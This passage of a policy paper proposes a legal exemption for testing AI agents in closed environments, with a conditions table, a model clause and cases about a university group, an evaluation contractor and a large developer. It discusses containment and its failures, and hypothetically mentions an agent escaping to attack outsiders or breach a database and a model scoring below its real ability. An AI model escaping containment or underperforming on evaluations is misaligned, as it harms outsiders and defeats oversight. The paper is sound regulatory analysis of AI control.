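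Some researchers say the AI Act is already too strict. Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that a scientist who uploads a model to a public website may be placing it on the market. The scientist could then have the same duties as a large company, without the money or staff to meet them. Major machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their models and code so that others can check the results. If publishing brings heavy duties, some researchers will probably keep their models private. But Wernick and Meding accept that reading the research exemptions too generously would let companies avoid the law.

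Even researchers who are exempt may feel they have to comply. Kostov (2026), in *„Privilegien“ bei der Erforschung maschinellen Lernens*, attributes this partly to the field's emphasis on practical application, since the results of pure science may soon become part of a product. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, expect approvals and paperwork to delay projects, burden small research centres most and push some work out of the EU. They point to data protection law, where they consider the research exemptions more formalistic than effective.

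These papers make legal arguments and predictions. None of them counts the studies that researchers have abandoned, moved abroad or left unpublished because of the AI Act, so there is about as little evidence that strict rules reduce research as there is that developers abuse the exemptions.

Approval schemes for other kinds of trial have had mixed results. Allen describes an international network of financial regulators that invited firms in 2020 to test products in several countries at once, provided they met the criteria of every country they chose. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and the network has not run a second round. Some of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but a process that let so few trials go ahead would seriously harm safety testing. By contrast, California's permits have not stopped companies from driving millions of test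 miles. A company there can make many journeys under one permit, and a rule for agents should likewise approve facilities rather than individual tests.

Strict rules could also discourage disclosure. If one reported leak ended the exemption for all of a developer's tests, its staff would have a strong reason to dismiss the leak as a minor fault and not report it. The developer should therefore lose the exemption only for the environment that leaked and any others with the same flaw. As with liability, hiding a leak should have worse consequences for the developer than reporting it.

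### Conditions for an exemption

Eight conditions could make the exemption harder to abuse:

| Condition | Route it answers | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Use called testing | A short document, with amendments when plans change | The operator can write a vague purpose |
| Time limit | Use called testing | Long studies need a renewal | The operator can restart the work under another name |
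| Registration | Split projects; contractors | Paperwork for operators and staff for the regulator | Unregistered tests remain invisible |
| Capability ceiling | Building the capability first | Delays work on the most capable models | A model can score below its real ability |
| Independent proof of containment | Live data that becomes a two-way link; hidden links between split parts | The assessor's fee and a possible wait | Unknown flaws, and settings that change after the visit |
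| No use of outputs in operations | People acting for the agent; use called testing | The company cannot use good work | Staff can reuse ideas they learned from the agent |
| Automatic loss when an agent reaches real systems | Connecting the agent later; any route that opens a connection | Interrupted research, and less reason to disclose | The operator has to notice |
| Liability whatever the label | Contractors; other countries | Insurance, which small testers may struggle to afford | Victims may not find the operator or be able to collect |

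The ban on using outputs and the automatic loss of the exemption deserve priority. Both depend on what people and agents do, and neither burdens an operator much if the test is closed and the operator only wants to learn from it. Stated purposes and time limits are easy to add but weak on their own. Registration is useful only if the regulator has people to read the register. Allen reports that running regulatory sandboxes for financial technology cost many governments more than they expected.

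The capability ceiling belongs only in a law that restricts capability. Such a law should still allow evaluations above the ceiling, but it can require a better facility for them.

### A model clause

The clause below assumes that the Act restricts both what agents may do and how capable they may become. The 90-day figure is a choice and isn't based on a research finding.

1. *Exemption. The restrictions on agents' conduct do not apply to an agent in a closed environment while its operator runs it for a purpose recorded beforehand. The exemption lasts 90 days, and the authority may renew it. Restarting the same work under another name does not restart the period.*
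2. *Closed environment. An environment is closed if the agent cannot affect anything outside it, directly, through another system or through a person who carries out its requests. Parts that exchange instructions or results count as one agent. A one-way feed of data does not open the environment, but this Act does not authorise the collection of that data.*
3. *Proof. The operator must register the facility, have an independent assessor test it, and repeat the assessor's checks after every change. An operator whose equipment has no connection to any network may certify this itself.*
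4. *Outputs. Nobody may use an exempt agent's output in ordinary operations, which include building another model. The operator may use the results to assess the agent or make it safer, publish findings and report security flaws.*
5. *Capability. The exemption does not cover training an agent beyond the capability ceiling. An operator may evaluate an agent above the ceiling only in a facility that the authority has approved for such agents.*
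6. *Loss. The exemption ends for every run in an environment when that environment stops being closed, whether or not the operator knows. On discovering this, the operator must stop the runs, keep the records, and notify the authority and anyone affected.*
7. *Liability. The operator and the developer are each liable for damage that the agent causes outside the environment, wherever they run the test and whatever they call it.*

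#### A university group

Four researchers want to know whether a small, freely available model overspends when simulated sellers pressure it. They run it for 60 days on one computer with no network connection. They write down their purpose, certify that the computer is offline and register it, which might take an afternoon and does not require an assessor.

Paragraph 4 protects the researchers when they publish their paper. They also upload their modified model so that others can repeat the experiment. Under this clause, the upload does not make them responsible for every later use, because the restrictions on conduct apply to whoever runs an agent. This avoids the problem Wernick and Meding describe, but only under this Act. The AI Act could still apply to the upload.

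If the group later wants live prices, the computer will need a network link, and the researchers will no longer be able to certify it themselves. They would need an assessor, whose fee might end the project. A shared university facility that an assessor has already tested would help, and so would downloading the prices on a different computer and carrying them over on a disk.

#### An evaluation contractor

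A contractor runs 6,000 hacking exercises in a week for four developers. It registered its facility in March, and an assessor found that the facility was closed to outside networks. On Tuesday an engineer changes a network setting and skips the checks. On Wednesday an agent loads an ordinary web page from the internet.

The exemption ended on Tuesday for every run that shared the setting, including runs in which no agent went online. The contractor has to stop them all and notify the authority, and the four developers may have to delay their releases. These are severe consequences for one harmless web page, but the same open connection could have let any of those agents attack a stranger. Nobody owes compensation, since the agent did no damage, but the contractor did break its duty to repeat the checks.

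If an agent had broken into a company's database on Wednesday, the company could have claimed its full loss from either the contractor or the agent's developer. This choice matters most when the contractor is abroad, where a court order may be hard to enforce. The developer probably has more money than the contractor and a business to protect in the company's country.

#### A developer running thousands of agents for a year

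For a year, a large developer runs 5,000 agents on a sealed network, where they propose experiments, write training code and analyse the results. The developer registers the project as a test of how well agents can do research, and an assessor confirms that the network is closed. Every quarter, engineers copy the best code into the system that trains the company's next model.

The project is not exempt, even though the containment works, because the company uses the agents' code to build another model, which paragraph 4 forbids. The 90-day limit is only a minor obstacle, because the authority could renew the period. Without the exemption, the company must follow the ordinary rules on human approval, monitoring and reporting. If the agents' work pushes the next model over the capability ceiling, the exemption does not cover that training either.

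The developer could still run a real test alongside this work. It might give 200 agents research problems that its staff have already solved, compare the answers and delete the code after six weeks. That test would be exempt, and the company and the regulator would learn from it how much research the agents can do without people.

The developer may object that all its research eventually contributes to later models. Pistillo raises a similar difficulty with the AI Act, because a general scientific finding can end up being used to train a commercial system. Paragraph 4 distinguishes publishing or assessing a result from putting an agent's work into the next model. Records of where code came from can show which of these happened, but not whether an engineer read an agent's idea during an exempt test and wrote new code based on it.
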